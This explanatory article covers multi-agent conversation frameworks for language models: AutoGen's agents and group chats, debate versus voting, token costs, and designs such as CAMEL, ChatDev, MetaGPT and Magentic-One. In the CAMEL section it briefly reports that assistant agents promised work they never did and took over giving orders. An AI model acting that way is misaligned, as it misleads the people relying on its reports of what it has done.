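# Multi-agent conversation frameworks for language models, and how the number of agents and rounds affects results

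## What counts as an agent, a round and a fair comparison

A multi-agent conversation framework is software that lets several agents, each built on a large language model, exchange messages to solve a task together. The framework creates the agents, passes messages between them, decides which agent speaks next and stops the exchange. AutoGen, an open-source framework from Microsoft, is the best known. Users choose how many agents to run and how often the agents answer one another. It is hard to establish whether raising either number gives better answers, mostly because doing so also raises the amount of computation.

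### Models, tokens and benchmarks

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. A token is about 3.5 English characters for Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. To write, the model gives every possible next token a probability, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The input text is called the context, and the part containing the user's instructions is called the prompt.

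Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, note that the same context can produce different outputs, and that a model keeps no memory from one conversation to the next because its parameters do not change in use. The randomness in outputs is why it can be worth asking one model the same question five times. A setting called temperature raises or lowers this randomness, though Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature zero.

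Because an agent has no memory of earlier turns, anything it needs from them has to go into its input again. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* explains that the input to each turn contains all the previous history. The context window is the hard limit on that input. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes how reasoning also gets worse as the context grows, which often makes the usable window much smaller than the official one.

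A language model on its own only produces text. To call a tool, it writes text in a fixed format that names an action, such as running a command on a computer. A separate program carries out the action and adds the result to the model's context.

Researchers mostly score these systems on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. Four recur in this field:

- GSM8K contains grade-school word problems in arithmetic, 1,319 of them in the test set.
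- MATH contains competition mathematics problems.
- MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.
- GPQA contains graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists.

The older benchmarks leave little room for improvement. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, already measured GPT-4 at 95.5% on a sample of GSM8K. Small samples also make comparisons less reliable. On 100 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of four percentage points, as large as many of the disputed gains.

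### Agents, turns and rounds

"Agent" has no settled definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which requires the model to direct its own process and use of tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires planning, adaptation and action with little or no human oversight. Most of the "agents" in debate experiments would not meet these definitions, because they have no tools and answer when a script calls them. Research on conversation frameworks uses the word more loosely, for a language model that has a role and its own message history and acts by sending messages or, in some cases, calling tools, so five agents may be five copies of one model.

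A turn is one reasoning step or message by one agent. A round is one pass in which every agent sees the others' latest answers and may revise its own. In a debate, the agents first answer separately and then go through one or more rounds. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) formalise this in *Debate or Vote*. Agent *i* gives an independent answer *y*(*i*,0). In round *t*, it receives the question and its neighbours' answers from round *t*−1, and produces *y*(*i*,*t*). After the last round, a vote picks the most common answer. With zero rounds, this procedure is a majority vote, so voting and debate differ only in the number of rounds.

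An agent's neighbours depend on the topology. In an all-to-all topology, every agent reads every answer, including its own last one. In a sparse topology, each agent reads only a few answers, and in a central one, a single agent collects the answers and writes the update. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, treats these topologies as directed graphs, where an edge means that one agent can see another's output. An orchestrator is a central agent that also divides the task, hands out the parts and combines the results, whereas debaters all work on the same question. Tillmann finds that most systems finish by a vote, a judge's decision or unanimous consent, nearly always with a cap on the number of rounds.

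### One problem, four procedures

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its method with an arithmetic problem about a treasure chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. That makes 140 rubies, 280 emeralds and 595 gems in all.

**One answer.** The model runs once, and no later step can catch a mistake. In the example, one of the two copies got the algebra wrong, settled on 40 rubies by trial and error and returned 225.

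In **self-revision**, the same agent gets its own answer back with an instruction to check it. The version Huang and colleagues tested takes three calls: answer, criticise, answer again. The agent may notice that 40 is not 35 fewer than 175, but it may also replace a correct 595 with a wrong answer.

In **five votes without exchange**, five copies answer and none sees another's work. Suppose they return 595, 595, 225, 560 and 420, where the last left out the diamonds. 595 wins with only two of the five votes. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the intuition that different correct lines of reasoning reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to scatter. But if three copies had all left out the diamonds, 420 would have won.

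In a debate, five agents might start from that same bad case, with three answers of 420 and two of 595. Each agent then reads all five solutions and updates its own. An agent that forgot the diamonds can see them in another agent's working, so the two correct agents might persuade the three wrong ones, which counting votes can't do, but the wrong agents might also persuade the correct ones.

In the two-agent transcript that Du and colleagues print, the agent that had first answered 225 corrected the number of rubies after one exchange, but misread the number of emeralds as twice the rubies minus 35 and changed its answer to 560. Both agents gave 595 only after a second exchange. The illustration labels the independent answers "Round 1", so its three rounds contain two exchanges. Other papers start counting at the first exchange, so "three rounds" can mean two exchanges or three.

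### What a debate costs

In an all-to-all team of *N* agents, each agent writes one independent answer and then another in each of *R* exchange rounds. If each answer is *L* tokens long, the team writes *N*(*R*+1)*L* tokens. Each agent also reads the team's *N* latest answers in every round, so the team reads *N*²*RL* tokens of answers. Five agents giving 400-token answers over three rounds write 8,000 tokens and read 30,000. The table compares these counts with those for simpler procedures, leaving out the question text and any history older than the last round.

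| Procedure | Calls | Tokens written | Answer tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 400 | 0 |
| One agent rewriting its answer three times | 4 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Five-way vote | 5 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Twenty-way vote | 20 | 8,000 | 0 |
| Five agents revising alone three times, then a vote | 20 | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Five agents debating for three rounds | 20 | 8,000 | 30,000 |

Doubling the team to ten doubles the number of tokens written and quadruples the number read, to 120,000. Reading grows only in proportion to the number of rounds if agents see just the latest answers. If they keep the whole transcript, each round adds to what they must read in every later round. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate*, derive the total for that case, which is *N*²*LR*(*R*+1)/2 in the notation used here. The five agents in the example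 would then read 60,000 tokens instead of 30,000, and 210,000 if there were six rounds.

Measured token use matches these formulas fairly well. *GroupDebate* (2024) ran four GPT-3.5 agents and compared independent answers alone with independent answers followed by three exchanges. Adding the exchanges increased token use 17-fold on GSM8K, 19-fold on MMLU and 29-fold on a set of arithmetic problems. The formulas give 16-fold if agents read only the latest answers and 28-fold if they read everything. On MATH, six agents could not complete a debate of three or more rounds because the prompts exceeded the model's context window.

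Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) count input and output tokens separately in *The Cost of Consensus*. They ran ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and more unusual numbers. Debating agents read 15,812 tokens per problem and wrote 2,428, while agents that revised alone read 3,060 and wrote 2,336, so nearly all the extra tokens in debate were input. These figures seem to cover a single round, because ten agents each reading nine explanations, cut to 140 tokens apiece, would read 12,600 tokens, close to the measured gap of 12,752.

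### Why beating a single answer proves little

If the five-agent debate scores ten points higher than one answer from the same model, the exchange of arguments is only one possible cause. The debate also drew five samples, gave every agent three chances to reconsider and processed 95 times as many tokens, and any of these could explain the gain. Sampling alone could explain part of it. If each answer is right 60% of the time and errors are independent, a majority vote among five answers is right 68% of the time without any conversation. A fair test needs baselines that keep the extra samples, revisions and tokens but remove the exchange of arguments.

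Majority voting uses the least compute of them. When the samples come from one model, it is also called self-consistency, after *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which found that accuracy was still improving at 40 samples. The number of votes matters a great deal when comparing voting with debate. Huang and colleagues reran a three-agent debate on the full GSM8K test set with GPT-3.5. After one exchange, which makes six responses, the debate scored 83.2%, compared with 82.5% for a three-way vote and 85.3% for a six-way vote. After two exchanges, which make nine responses, it scored 83.0%, compared with 88.2% for a nine-way vote. Debate therefore did slightly better than voting when the number of agents was matched, but worse when the number of responses was matched.

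Voting does not control for the chance to reconsider an answer, so a fair comparison should also include self-revision. Self-revision does not reliably improve results: in the same 2023 experiments, two passes of it lowered GPT-4's score on GSM8K from 95.5% to 89.0%. But it can be a demanding baseline when several agents revise separately and then vote. On GSM-Hard, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that ten agents working this way, without seeing each other's work, scored 61.0%, compared with 58.8% for debate and 25.6% for a single answer.

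The remaining baseline is one agent with the team's whole budget. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) give a single call all the thinking tokens that a team would divide among its members. They also give a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to do well. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in the single agent's context and *M* the messages that a team computes from *C*. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that *I*(*Y*;*C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*;*M*), which means the messages cannot carry more information about the answer than the context they came from. The best possible prediction of *Y* from *C* is therefore wrong no more often than the best possible prediction from *M*.

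The theorem assumes that the single agent reads its context as well as possible, which real models do not. Tran and Kiela accept that the guarantee no longer holds once a long or noisy context degrades the single agent's reading far enough, and that a team that filters or divides the material may then do better. The theorem also does not apply when team members bring in information that the single agent never receives.

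An equal-budget comparison has to specify the unit of budget, and the choice can decide the result. The five-agent debate makes 20 calls and writes 8,000 tokens, so it matches a 20-way vote on both measures. If tokens read are counted too, it matches a 95-way vote. If the budget is money and a token read costs a fifth as much as a token written, it matches a 35-way vote. Tran and Kiela count only thinking tokens, not prompts or final answers. This favours teams because the text agents read from each other isn't counted, so a win for the single agent under that rule is stronger evidence than a win for the team.

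Systems given the same thinking budget may still use different amounts of it. With Gemini 2.5, Tran and Kiela found that the visible thinking from a single call levelled off well below the requested budget, while teams, which make several calls, produced more under the same budget. They added a second single-agent version whose prompt asks for a longer analysis before the answer.

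## How AutoGen runs a conversation

The debates described so far follow a fixed sequence of steps, whereas in AutoGen the content of a message can determine what happens next. Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) presented AutoGen as a general-purpose tool for building applications. A developer can program a debate with it, but in most of the paper's examples the agents do different jobs.

### Agents that reply automatically

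The basic unit is the conversable agent, a program object with a role that exchanges messages with other agents and keeps its own history of them. Its `generate_reply` function produces a response to each incoming message. The response can come from a language model, from a person at the keyboard, or from running code or another tool. Some agents contain no language model, so the term "agent" is broader in AutoGen than in most of the research.

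Two ready-made agents are enough for many tasks. AssistantAgent is a language model with built-in instructions for solving problems by writing code. UserProxyAgent stands in for the user. It asks a person for input and, if it gets none, runs any code in the message and sends back the output. AG2, a project that split off from AutoGen, still documents this design. According to its *UserProxyAgent* page, the proxy has no language model by default and asks for human input every time a message arrives.

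A mechanism called auto-reply keeps the conversation going without a central controller. When the assistant sends a message to the proxy, the proxy's receive function calls `generate_reply` and sends the result back to the assistant, which does the same. This loop runs until a stopping condition is met. Developers only have to configure the agents and send the first message, but they can also register their own reply functions, for example one that makes an agent consult a third agent before it answers.

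Developers control the loop through prompts and through code. AssistantAgent's built-in prompt tells the model to fix its code and try again after an error, and to write the word TERMINATE when the task is done. Python code sets the stopping test, the maximum number of automatic replies and how often the system asks a person for input. Wu and colleagues combined the two in a document-search application. They told the assistant to reply "UPDATE CONTEXT" if the passages it had received did not contain the answer, and the other agent's code responded to that phrase by fetching more passages. About 19.4% of questions triggered this extra search. Prompts are less dependable than code because models do not follow every instruction, so Wu and colleagues advise designers to add other ways of handling failures.

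An agent can also hold a conversation before replying, which AutoGen calls a nested chat. In AG2's tutorial, one agent receives a request to turn the number 3 into 7. It starts a five-agent group chat to find the operations, then a chat with a code-writing agent to check them, and finally a chat with an agent that writes a poem about the result. The sender receives only the poem, as a single reply from one agent, so the number of agents in a system depends on whether one counts those inside nested chats.

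### A coding task between two agents

An AutoGen notebook shows the loop on a small task. The assistant uses GPT-4 at temperature zero, and the proxy runs without human input and can send at most ten automatic replies. The proxy first sends a request for today's date and a comparison of the year-to-date gains of Meta and Tesla shares.

The assistant replies with two short Python scripts, one to print the date and one to download share prices and calculate the gains. The proxy finds the code and runs it. The first script prints 12 April 2024, but the second crashes because it uses a variable, `today`, that only the first script defined. The proxy sends back the error text and an exit code of 1, which means the program failed.

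In the fourth message, the assistant defines the missing variable and resends the script. The script crashes again, this time because it looks for Meta under its old ticker symbol, FB, and finds no data. The download error suggests the symbol may no longer be listed. The assistant works out that the symbol is now META, changes it, and moves the end date back by a day. The third attempt succeeds, and the proxy returns a gain of 50.11% for Meta and a loss of 30.86% for Tesla. The assistant's last message repeats these figures and ends with TERMINATE, which meets the proxy's stopping condition.

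The chat took eight messages, four from each agent. AutoGen recorded 8,224 tokens read and 1,264 written, at a cost of 32 cents.

Only one language model took part. It could repair the script because the error messages gave it new information from outside. The data processing inequality doesn't rule out an improvement in such cases, but a single agent with a code tool would have received the same errors. The check is also fairly weak, because an exit code of 0 shows only that the program ran to the end. Analysts usually calculate a year-to-date gain from the last closing price of the previous year, but this script starts from the first closing price of the new year, and neither agent pointed out the difference.

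### The same task in a group chat

In a group chat, more than two agents share one thread of messages. An agent called the GroupChatManager repeatedly selects a speaker, collects that agent's message and broadcasts it to the others. In a pilot study, Wu and colleagues used four agents: a user proxy for human input, an engineer that writes and fixes code, a critic that reviews it and an executor that runs it.

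This group might handle the question about share prices as follows. The user proxy sends the question to the manager, which broadcasts it and picks the engineer. The engineer writes the script, and the critic finds the undefined variable before anything runs. The engineer corrects it, and the executor runs the script and reports that FB returned no data. The engineer changes the symbol, and the executor runs the script again. The engineer then gives the answer and ends the chat.

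This imagined version also takes eight messages, with the critic's review replacing one failed run, but it needs 12 model calls compared with four in the two-agent chat. The engineer and critic make five between them, and the manager makes seven to choose the speakers.

According to Microsoft's *agentchat.groupchat* reference page, the manager by default prompts a language model to choose the next speaker. The prompt describes a role-play game, lists the roles, includes the conversation so far and asks for the name of the next role. If the reply names several agents or none, the manager asks again, up to twice by default, before using the next agent in the list. Developers can replace this procedure with a fixed rotation, random selection, a person's choice or a function of their own. They can also specify which agents may speak after which, though every agent still receives every message.

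An agent that sees the whole thread may still not use the latest result. AG2's tutorial has a group in which four agents each perform one operation (adding 1, subtracting 1, doubling or halving) and a fifth repeats numbers. The group turns 3 into 13 and is then asked to turn 13 into 32. The doubling agent starts by returning 26, but the adding agent then returns 14, apparently because it added 1 to the original 13. The chat continues with 28, 15 and 30, then stops at its limit of six messages. Adding 1 three times and then doubling would have reached 32 in four steps, within the limit.

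### Setting the number of agents and the length of the chat

The developer sets the number of agents in a group chat by listing them when creating it. Several settings control the length of a conversation, and they count different things:

| Setting | Where it applies | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| `agents` | Group chat | The participants, not including the manager |
| `max_round` | Group chat | The number of single messages, including the first |
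| `max_turns` | Two-agent chat | The number of back-and-forth pairs, so a value of 2 allows four messages |
| `max_consecutive_auto_reply` | One agent | The number of automatic replies to the same sender |
| `is_termination_msg` | One agent | A test for whether an incoming message should end the chat |

According to Microsoft's *Terminating Conversations Between Agents*, the last two settings end a chat immediately if the agent's human-input mode is set to never ask for input. In the other modes, the chat can stay open.

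A "round" in an AutoGen group chat is a single message, unlike a round of debate. *Planning and Stock Report Generation*, a lesson in an online course, runs a group of five agents with `max_round` set to ten. That allows an average of two messages per agent, but the manager could pick one agent five times and another not at all.

If the message limit stays the same, adding agents therefore spreads the same number of messages across more roles. Suppose a chat contains ten messages of 400 tokens each, and every speaker after the first is a language model that reads the whole thread. The speakers read 18,000 tokens in total, and the manager reads another 18,000 to select them. These totals are the same for three agents as for ten, apart from the longer list of roles in the manager's prompt. In an all-to-all debate, by contrast, doubling the number of agents quadruples the reading.

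The agents in these chats mostly divide the work. One writes code, another runs it, and a third may review it. They do not each solve the problem separately or vote at the end. An extra agent usually adds a function such as checking or searching, whereas an extra debater adds another attempt at the same answer. A gain from adding a code executor is therefore poor evidence that a debate would benefit from a sixth agent or a fourth round.

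### What the 2023 experiments measured

Wu and colleagues tested AutoGen on several applications using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The experimental designs matter more here than the scores, which are now mainly of historical interest. People have often taken the results as evidence for using several agents, but most of the experiments changed something else along with the number of agents.

#### Mathematics

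The largest experiment used all 5,000 problems in the MATH test set. With GPT-4 as the model, the AssistantAgent and UserProxyAgent pair solved 69.48% of them, compared with 55.18% for GPT-4 alone. The sample is far too large for chance to explain the 14-point gap, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of agents. Both systems contained just one language model, and only the pair could run Python with an algebra library, read the errors and try again.

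A smaller experiment compared more systems on 120 problems from the hardest level, 20 from each of six subjects, and AutoGen scored highest. ChatGPT with Code Interpreter, one of the other systems tested, is a fairer comparison than GPT-4 alone because it is a single assistant that could also run code. But its prompts and error handling still differed from AutoGen's, so we can't tell from the result what the second agent contributed.

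The same experiment included a debate between an affirmative and a negative agent, with a moderator. The debate scored lower than GPT-4 alone, so Wu and colleagues left it out of the full test. Access to Python did improve GPT-4's results on these problems.

#### A separate safety check

The coding application answers questions about supply chains, such as what would happen if a supplier could no longer ship to a particular coffee roastery. A Commander agent passes the question to a Writer agent, which writes code to answer it. A Safeguard agent then checks whether the code is safe to run. If it is, the Commander runs it and the Writer explains the output. If the Safeguard flags the code as unsafe or the code crashes, the Commander sends the problem back to the Writer.

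To test this division of labour, Wu and colleagues compared it with a single agent that did both the writing and the checking. They used 100 coding tasks, half safe and half unsafe, and scored how well each version identified unsafe code. The F1 score they used combines the share of warnings that were correct with the share of unsafe code that the system caught. The multi-agent version raised this score by 8% with GPT-4 and by 35% with GPT-3.5.

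This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the number of agents than the mathematics tests do, because both versions had the same duties. But the Safeguard also had its own instructions and message history, and a single model might have gained as much from a separate call with a fresh prompt. The much smaller gain with GPT-4 suggests that the separation matters less for a stronger model. The test also doesn't show whether the team answered the supply-chain questions better.

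#### A third agent for household tasks

ALFWorld is a text-based simulation of household tasks, such as heating an apple and putting it in the fridge. In the two-agent version, an assistant running on GPT-3.5 proposes actions, and an executor matches each proposal to the most similar valid action and reports what happened. A three-agent version adds a grounding agent, which supplies basic facts about the simulated world, such as the rule that you must pick up an object before examining it. The grounding agent supplies these facts at the start of a task and whenever the assistant proposes the same action three times in a row.

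On 134 tasks, the two-agent version succeeded 54% of the time on average over three attempts, and the three-agent version 69%. The best of the three attempts gave 63% and 77%. The third agent, called the grounding agent, also gave the assistant new information. Wu and colleagues had studied the system's failed attempts and written down the knowledge it lacked, and the grounding agent passed this on. They did not test whether putting the same sentences in the assistant's prompt, and repeating them by a simple rule, would have worked equally well. The results are therefore better evidence for providing these facts at the right time than for adding a third agent.

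#### Two agents against four

The group-chat pilot varied the number of agents directly. Wu and colleagues wrote 12 complex tasks and gave them to a two-agent system and to the group of four described above. They also ran the same group with a different prompt for choosing the next speaker. This prompt dropped the role-play framing and just combined the roles, the history and the next speaker's task.

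| System | Model | Tasks solved, of 12 | Average model calls | Failures to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | GPT-3.5 | 8 | 9.9 | 9 |
| Four agents, role-play prompt | GPT-3.5 | 9 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Four agents, task-style prompt | GPT-3.5 | 7 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Two agents | GPT-4 | 9 | 6.8 | 3 |
| Four agents, role-play prompt | GPT-4 | 11 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Four agents, task-style prompt | GPT-4 | 8 | 4.0 | 0 |

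The four-agent group with the role-play prompt solved one more task than the two-agent pair when both used GPT-3.5, and two more when both used GPT-4. These differences are too small to establish much. With GPT-4, the two systems together failed in four of 24 runs. If those failures had been split at random between the systems, a gap of at least two tasks would have appeared 59% of the time.

The speaker-selection prompt affected results more than the number of agents did. With GPT-4, the same four agents solved 11 tasks under one prompt and eight under the other, fewer than the two-agent team solved. The four-agent setup also added a critic and changed how the conversation ended, so even a bigger study with this design could not show that team size alone caused a gain.

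The most noticeable difference was that, with GPT-3.5, the two-agent system failed to end its conversation properly on nine of the 12 tasks, which probably accounts for much of its higher number of calls. If the reported averages leave out the manager's own calls, the group's reduction in calls is smaller than the table shows.

### From AutoGen to Microsoft Agent Framework

Microsoft released a rewritten AutoGen, version 0.4, in January 2025. The new version is event-driven. A component called the runtime delivers messages, and agents act when they receive one. Group chat remained as a ready-made team built on this system. According to Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.teams* page, developers give a team its participants, a termination condition and a maximum number of turns.

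Version 0.4 changed how some settings behave while keeping their names or purposes. In a version 0.4 team, `max_turns` counts single responses, whereas in the older two-agent chat it counted pairs of messages. The older group chat let the same agent speak twice in a row by default, but Microsoft's model-selected group chat in version 0.4 does not. Two experiments that used AutoGen may therefore have run conversations under different rules, even with the same agents and the same stated limit.

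Some of AutoGen's original developers started AG2 in late 2024 as a fork, an independently maintained copy of the code. It kept the older design's conversable agents and group chats and added more ways to control who speaks, such as explicit handoffs from one agent to another. That code is now called AG2 Classic and is in maintenance mode. AG2's *Orchestration Patterns* page directs users to AG2 version 1.0 or later, a different software package.

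Microsoft's own successor to AutoGen is Microsoft Agent Framework, which combines AutoGen's methods for coordinating agents with Semantic Kernel, the company's toolkit for building AI into business software. When the preview came out in October 2025, InfoQ (2025) listed group chat, debate and reflection among the features it took from AutoGen. Microsoft (2026) announced version 1.0 on 3 April 2026, with stable interfaces and long-term support. The announcement lists five supported patterns: sequential work, concurrent work, handoffs, group chat and Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator plans and assigns the work. It does not list debate, although developers can still program a debate themselves.

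AutoGen remains available, but Microsoft has reduced its support. When Microsoft previewed Agent Framework, it promised continued bug fixes, security patches and stability updates for AutoGen, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*. In a notice on the *AutoGen* code repository, Microsoft now describes the project as "community managed going forward" and says it will get no new features. Microsoft tells new users to start with Agent Framework and encourages existing users to migrate.

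## Other ways to organise a conversation

The designer of a multi-agent conversation has to decide which agent speaks next, what each agent can see, which agents can overrule others and when the conversation ends. These choices affect what an extra agent or round can add, and other frameworks make them differently from AutoGen's group chat.

### CAMEL: one agent instructs another

In *CAMEL* (2023), Li, Hammoud and colleagues pair an "AI user", which gives instructions, with an "AI assistant", which carries them out. A person supplies only an idea and two roles. In their main example, the idea is a trading bot, and the roles are a stock trader for the AI user and a Python programmer for the assistant. Another agent, the task specifier, first turns the idea into a specific task, which is to build a bot that trades on the mood of social media comments about a share. The trader then tells the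 programmer to install the necessary libraries, and the programmer replies with the commands and asks for the next request. The trader tells it to import the libraries, and the exchange continues in the same way. Both the trader and the programmer see the whole conversation.

The AI user decides what to do and when the task is finished. In early trials the pairs often went wrong. Assistants started giving orders, repeated their instructions back or promised work they never did, and some pairs thanked each other indefinitely. Li and colleagues therefore added rules that end a conversation when the AI user declares the task done or gives no instruction for three rounds, when the assistant starts giving instructions, when either agent reaches the model's token limit, or after 40 messages, which also limits cost.

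People who compared results on 100 tasks preferred CAMEL's solution to a single GPT-3.5 answer in 76% of votes, and the single answer in 10%. But GPT-4, a stronger model, had condensed each CAMEL conversation into a final solution and had not edited the single answers, so some of CAMEL's advantage may have come from that editing.

### ChatDev and MetaGPT: imitation software companies

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) links several two-agent dialogues into a fixed sequence: design, code writing, code completion, review and testing. In each step, one agent gives instructions and the other proposes solutions. A step ends when two revisions in a row leave the code unchanged, or after ten exchanges. Only the agreed solution goes on to the next phase, so the tester never receives the design discussion.

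If a user requests the board game Gomoku, for example, agents playing the chief executive and the chief technology officer might agree on a design, and a programmer might then write the game. A reviewer notices an unfinished function, which the programmer completes. A tester then runs the program and reports a missing module. Before changing anything, the programmer can ask exactly which module to import. Qian and colleagues built in these questions because vague instructions often led to faulty code.

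They also tested how much each part contributes. After the full sequence, 88% of the programs ran. When they stopped after the first draft of the code, 77% ran, and when they kept every step but deleted the role descriptions from the prompts, 58% ran. The role descriptions therefore mattered more here than the later rounds of review and testing.

Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) worried that free conversation distorts information as it passes from agent to agent, so *MetaGPT* keeps the idea of a software company but replaces most of the dialogue with structured documents. For the same Gomoku request, a product manager would write a requirements document. An architect would turn it into a list of files, data structures and interfaces, and a project manager would divide up the work. An engineer would then write the code, run tests and try up to three times to fix errors. Finally, a quality-assurance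 agent would write further tests.

The agents share documents through a common pool. Each agent subscribes to the kinds of document its role needs and starts work only when all of them have arrived. Subscribing keeps irrelevant text out of the agent's context. But work mostly passes forward from one agent to the next, so a mistake in the requirements can affect everything that follows.

Hong and colleagues also varied the number of roles. An engineer working alone scored 1 out of 4 for whether its code worked, and a team of four scored 4, while the cost rose from $0.92 to $1.39. That is a large gain for little money, but they measured it on only two tasks. Each added role also came with its own instructions and document, so a single agent writing the same documents one after another might have improved the score as much.

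### Why the two papers name different winners

Both papers compare ChatDev with MetaGPT, and each finds its own system far ahead:

| | *MetaGPT* | *ChatDev* |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Seven, from the 70 its authors wrote | The authors' own collection of 1,200 task descriptions |
| Measure of "executability" | Human rating from 1 (does not work) to 4 (flawless) | Share of programs that compile and run |
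| MetaGPT's result | 3.75 | 41% |
| ChatDev's result | 2.25 | 88% |

The two results for ChatDev are compatible. On the human scale, a 2 means that the program runs but has faults, so a system whose programs nearly all run could average 2.25. The results for MetaGPT are much harder to reconcile. With an average of 3.75, at most one program in 12 can have failed, even if all the others were flawless, but Qian and colleagues found that more than half of MetaGPT's programs failed.

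Differences in the tasks or the underlying model could explain this. Qian and colleagues ran every system on GPT-3.5, whereas Hong and colleagues report their best scores on public coding tests with GPT-4. Each team may also have known better how to get good results from its own software. In both papers, MetaGPT used more tokens than ChatDev, by 62% in the MetaGPT paper and 28% in the ChatDev paper.

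Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7*, points out that the field has no standard way to settle such a conflict. (He attributes the 41% to MetaGPT's own paper, but both percentages come from ChatDev's.) When a system's developers also choose the tasks, the measure and the settings, their results can show that it works on those tasks, but not how it ranks against its rivals. Even a public benchmark only partly solves this problem. Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, split a set of web tasks in two and debugged their system on one half. It then solved 35.1% of that half and 30.5% of the other. They took this as a sign of mild overfitting, though a gap of that size could also be due to chance.

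### A debate with a judge

In the debates described earlier, agents answer at the same time and usually vote on the final answer. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023), two debaters speak in turn and a third agent, the judge, decides. The second debater is prompted to disagree with the first, and all three agents can read the whole debate. After both debaters have spoken, the judge decides whether they have found the correct solution. If they haven't, the debate continues for up to three rounds, after which the judge has to extract an answer from the transcript.

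One of their questions is how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. The affirmative side divides the larger circumference by the smaller and answers three. The negative side objects that the circle also turns once by travelling around the other, which makes four. The judge correctly accepts four and ends the debate, whereas a vote between the two debaters would have been tied.

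On translation tasks, Liang and colleagues ran debates for a fixed number of passes and found that quality was highest after one. Letting the judge decide when to stop gave better results than any fixed number of passes.

The disadvantage is that the result depends on one agent. Tillmann warns that a flawed judge can bias it, for example by favouring answers because of where they appear. When Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge debates between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, it chose GPT-4's answer in 136 of 200 cases when GPT-4 argued the negative side and in 120 when it argued the affirmative. They suspected that the judge favoured its own model. However, GPT-4 was also the stronger model, so its answers may have been better, and Liang and colleagues did not try a GPT-3.5 judge on the same pairing.

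### Workflows drawn as graphs

LangGraph, a library from LangChain, lets developers define in advance the paths a conversation can take. According to LangChain's *Graph API* documentation, a graph has three parts. The state is a shared record of the work so far. Nodes are functions that read the state and return updates to it, either by calling a language model or by running ordinary code. Edges determine which node runs next. Some always lead to the same node, while others depend on a function that inspects the state.

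Suppose a user asks for a comparison of sales in three countries. A planning node lists the countries, and the graph starts three copies of a research node, one for each country. Their findings go into a shared list. New values replace old ones by default, so the developer has to specify that findings should be added to the list. A writing node then drafts the report, and a checking node looks for errors. A conditional edge leads from there either to the end or back to the writing node.

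LangGraph counts progress in super-steps, and nodes that run in parallel share a super-step. The example takes four super-steps if the first draft passes, and would still take four with 30 countries. Each rejected draft adds two. A run ends when no node has work left. The default limit is 25 super-steps, which allows ten rewrites in the example. A run that exceeds the limit produces an error, whereas the judge in a debate has to give an answer when the debate reaches its limit.

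A graph doesn't have to contain several agents. The checking node could be a language model with its own role, or it could be ten lines of code that add up the figures. The code would often be cheaper and more reliable.

### Magentic-One: an orchestrator with separate workers

In Magentic-One, which Fourney and colleagues at Microsoft built on AutoGen, an orchestrator decides the order of work. The four workers are a web browser agent, a file reader, a coder and a terminal that runs code without using a language model.

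The orchestrator first lists the facts it has been given, the facts it needs to look up or work out, and its educated guesses, and then makes a plan. Before each step it answers five questions: whether the task is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next and what that agent should do. It also counts the steps on which the team seems stuck. Once the count passes two, it reviews what went wrong, revises the facts and the plan, and clears the workers' contexts before they start again.

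Fourney and colleagues give the example of a request for slides about recent AI safety papers. The orchestrator sends the browser agent to find and download papers, then asks the file reader to extract the main points. The coder writes a program that builds the slides, and the terminal runs it. If the program crashes, the error goes back to the coder. *AgentX*, a 2025 paper that ran Magentic-One alongside other designs, reports that the workers receive the fact sheet, the plan and other workers' summaries of their tool results, but not the full contexts behind those summaries.

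Fourney and colleagues also replaced this orchestrator with a simple one based on AutoGen's group chat, which only picks the next speaker. With the same four workers, performance fell by 31% on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and calculations. This is fairly direct evidence that coordination matters, but the change removed the plan, the progress checks and the explicit instructions together, so the result doesn't show which of them helped. Removing individual workers lowered performance by 21% to 39%, mostly because the team lost tools it needed, such as a file reader for questions about files.

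The designs differ on all four choices:

| Design | Who speaks next | What an agent sees | Who can overrule whom | What ends the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen group chat | Usually a model's choice | The whole thread | No fixed authority | A stopping test or message limit |
| CAMEL | The two agents alternate | The whole conversation | The AI user directs the assistant | The AI user's decision, a broken role or a limit |
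| ChatDev | Pairs alternate within fixed steps | The current dialogue and earlier solutions | The instructor directs the assistant | For each step, two unchanged revisions or ten exchanges |
| MetaGPT | A fixed order of roles | The documents its role needs | Earlier documents guide later roles | The end of the sequence, with up to three attempts at fixing code |
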